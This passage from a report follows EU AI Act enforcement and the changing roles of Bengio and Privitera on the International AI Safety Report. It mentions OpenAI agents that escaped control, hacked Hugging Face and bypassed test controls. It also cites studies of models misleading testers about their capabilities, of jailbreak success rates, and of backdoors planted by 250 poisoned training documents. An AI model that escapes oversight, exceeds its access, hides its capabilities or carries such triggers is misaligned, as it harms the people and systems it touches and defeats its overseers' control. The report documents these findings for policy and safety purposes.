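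The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In a July 2025 statement, the Code's drafters had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, better pay for technical experts and much faster hiring. They had also asked for a separate whistleblower channel, which the AI Office has since set up.

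On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. The AI Office now expected companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

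By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with inspections and, if necessary, fines. The letter's signatories pointed out that the Code's most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

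## Public presentations, and changes of role since February 2025

No known programme or recording lists both Privitera and Bengio as speakers at a public event on the Report or the Code, although they may have shared a stage without any online record of it. The closest documented case is from November 2024, when the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's working groups discussed the first draft with participants in group meetings and a plenary. Both men had a role in those meetings as chairs or vice-chairs, but it is unclear which of them explained which rules. Their other documented appearances were separate, and most were Bengio's.

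### Separate appearances

It is unclear who presented the Interim Report in Seoul in May 2024. Bengio himself presented the first Report on 6 February 2025 at the École normale supérieure, a university in Paris, four days before the AI Action Summit opened. According to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, he said that "proof is steadily appearing" of risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks. He also feared that humans might lose control of AI systems in the longer term.

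Bengio had several other engagements in Paris around that time. ICT4Peace lists him among the keynote speakers at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which met at the OECD's headquarters on 6 and 7 February. On 8 February he gave his talk on the Code's security rules. He was also on the programme for Renaissance Numérique's evening event on AI testing, *AI evaluation and learning from high stakes industries and technologies*, with ten minutes to present the Report. He was to speak after Bernard Cazeneuve, a former French prime minister, and before a panel that included Microsoft's head of responsible AI.

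These audiences had come to hear about AI safety, but there was less interest in it at the summit itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers relegated discussion of the Report to a back room. Talks on new security threats took place in hotels around the city. Ó hÉigeartaigh had wanted Paris to continue the work begun at Bletchley and was openly disappointed, but his account is consistent with the speech by the American vice-president, JD Vance, who told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

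Privitera's best-documented solo talk was a 20-minute keynote in Berlin on 16 September 2025, at the AI & Data Summit of Bitkom, the German digital industry's association. The title, *Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe* (Bitkom, 2025), suggests that he spoke about the conditions for developing advanced AI in Europe, the main subject of his editorial with Schnitzer that year. The programme gives no summary, so it is unclear whether he discussed the Report or the Code.

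Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) contains the fullest record of a session on the Report, with a transcript and summary of a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Privitera was not on the panel, where Bengio spoke with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, the director of the UK AI Security Institute, Adam Beaumont, and two of the Report's senior advisers, Alondra Nelson and Lee Tiedrich.

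Tiedrich asked Bengio what had changed most since 2025. Bengio named AI agents, which can work on a problem for hours or days without supervision. A person using a chatbot normally reads its answer before acting on it, but an agent may have passwords and internet access and can act on its own. Agents had also begun to interact with one another, and he found the early signs "a bit concerning". Teo spoke about turning such findings into rules, and warned that badly aimed rules could slow innovation and give citizens a false sense of protection.

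By then the Report's new lead writer, Stephen Clare, was also presenting it. On 10 February he discussed the 2026 edition with Stephen Casper, who wrote its section on technical safeguards, in *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), a podcast from the American think tank CSIS. Clare also joined a panel on the Report, recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. There is no comparable record of Privitera explaining the first Report to an audience.

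### What the two men say about risk, regulation and uncertainty

Bengio tends to separate what he says as chair from what he says as a researcher. In his interview with Transformer at the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that the slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", but did not tell them which laws to pass. Speaking as a researcher, he argued that an international agreement on AI was in countries' "rational interest", because each wants the others to follow rules, and compared it to the management of nuclear risks. He also worried that companies could use AI to entrench monopolies and that politicians could use it against their opponents.

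Most of Privitera's known statements are written and addressed to German politicians. In them he makes specific demands, such as limiting strict rules to the strongest models or founding a German AI Security Institute. Bengio avoids such demands as chair. Privitera's tone is also different. He and Leicht, for example, opened their 2024 article with AI's importance to economic and security policy, while Bengio more often starts with risks such as deception by AI systems or loss of control. Some of this contrast arises because Bengio was presenting a report on risks and Privitera was writing for a think tank that lobbies the German government.

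Transformer asked Bengio whether researchers could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, before AI transforms society. "I really don't know," he replied. In New Delhi he said that "we must accept the prevailing uncertainty" and prepare for every scenario that scientists consider plausible. Privitera's proposed institute would be one way to prepare.

Bengio also seems to want the Report to address policy more directly. According to Digital Watch, he suggested in New Delhi that scientists should set out possible measures and their likely consequences without choosing between them. This would probably comply with the ban on recommendations. It would also partly meet Seoighe's 2024 request for more on regulatory approaches.

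### From lead writer to consultant

When the first Report came out, the UK government said it would provide the secretariat until the Report had "a suitable long-term international home". A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) still supplied nine of the secretariat's 14 members. Mila supplied the other five, up from two. Bengio remained chair, but Privitera and Mindermann changed roles.

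| Period or publication | Privitera | Mindermann | Lead writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Report, January 2025 | Lead writer | Scientific lead | Privitera |
| Planning of the 2026 edition, February to July 2025 | Special Adviser to the Chair | Scientific Adviser to the Chair | Unclear |
| Key Updates, October and November 2025 | Writing group, "Interim Lead 2026" | Writing group, "Interim Lead 2026" | Clare and Prunkl |
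| 2026 edition, February 2026 | Consultant since July 2025 | Consultant since July 2025 | Clare and Prunkl |

The titles "Interim Lead 2026" and "Adviser to the Chair" probably describe the same work. If so, Privitera and Mindermann led the planning of the second edition until Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria, took over. Neither the Key Updates nor the contributor list of the 2026 edition explains the handover. The biography of Privitera that Bitkom used for his keynote still called him "a lead writer" of the Report, although Clare and Prunkl held that title by the following month.

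The planning phase ended in the same month as the drafting of the Code, so for about five months Privitera advised Bengio on the next Report while both worked on the last drafts of the Code. They had also worked on the two projects at the same time in late 2024. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute its narrower scope to "extensive consultation". They do not say who proposed the change or when, but Privitera may have contributed to the decision.

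The Key Updates are short reports that Bengio's team introduced in 2025 because, as Bengio wrote in the first one, the field was moving too quickly "for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The October update covers new capabilities and their risks. For instance, laboratory studies had found that some models misled testers about what the models could do.

The November update is closer to Privitera's work on the Code because it deals with safeguards and risk management. Bengio wrote in its foreword that training and monitoring techniques had improved, but that it was "often uncertain" how well they prevented harm. Given ten attempts, skilled attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents planted in the training data could make a model misbehave when it received a particular prompt. These results suggest that companies would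 find it hard to meet the Code's standard of robustness against attackers.

Bengio's team divided the writing differently for the 2026 edition, which had no scientific lead. The team had two lead writers, and below them three chapter leads, four core writers and a larger writing group. KIRA was still represented on the team by Philip Fox, one of the core writers, and Anton Leicht was an informal reviewer.

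### The loss of American support

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 without US backing. Bengio confirmed at the launch that the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The first Report had listed Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce on its Expert Advisory Panel.

The panel still had 30 countries in the November update but 29 in the February edition, according to Bengio and colleagues, so the United States probably withdrew late. The loss is not obvious from the official press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which refers to "more than 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

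The Commerce Department did not explain the decision. The US government may have disliked the content, or it may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued in his article on the Paris summit that a tighter focus on the most advanced models would make American support easier to win. The new edition had that focus but still lost American support.

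The withdrawal had little effect on the text because no government has a veto over it. Researchers at American universities still wrote parts of it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among its reviewers. The political effect is greater because the United States is home to most of the leading AI developers, and the government with the most power over them no longer endorses the Report as a shared account of the evidence.

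### Both men in 2026

Bengio took on a second international report in 2026. He co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, and the co-chairs presented the findings by video link at a UN briefing with the secretary-general, António Guterres. Mila, Bengio's institute, says that several of its other members also contributed.

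The panel's remit is wider than the 2026 Report's, also covering human rights, the environment, education and child safety. Its preliminary report describes the same evidence dilemma, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio's statement was blunter than his forewords to the Report. He said science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

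The panel then presented its report to governments in Geneva, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings reports that the United States took part at working level. The US sent a White House science adviser, who spoke mainly about economic growth and AI adoption.

In September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). The warning apparently concerned the July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. Five months before the incident, Bengio had said in New Delhi that agents with internet access needed to become much more reliable before companies could deploy them safely.

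Privitera's latest documented role on the Report is as a consultant on the 2026 edition, which still gives KIRA as his affiliation. The Bundestag's lobby register listed him as KIRA's managing director in December 2025. There is little public information about what he did during the rest of 2026. He may still have been active, since a policy think tank does much of its work in private conversations with officials.
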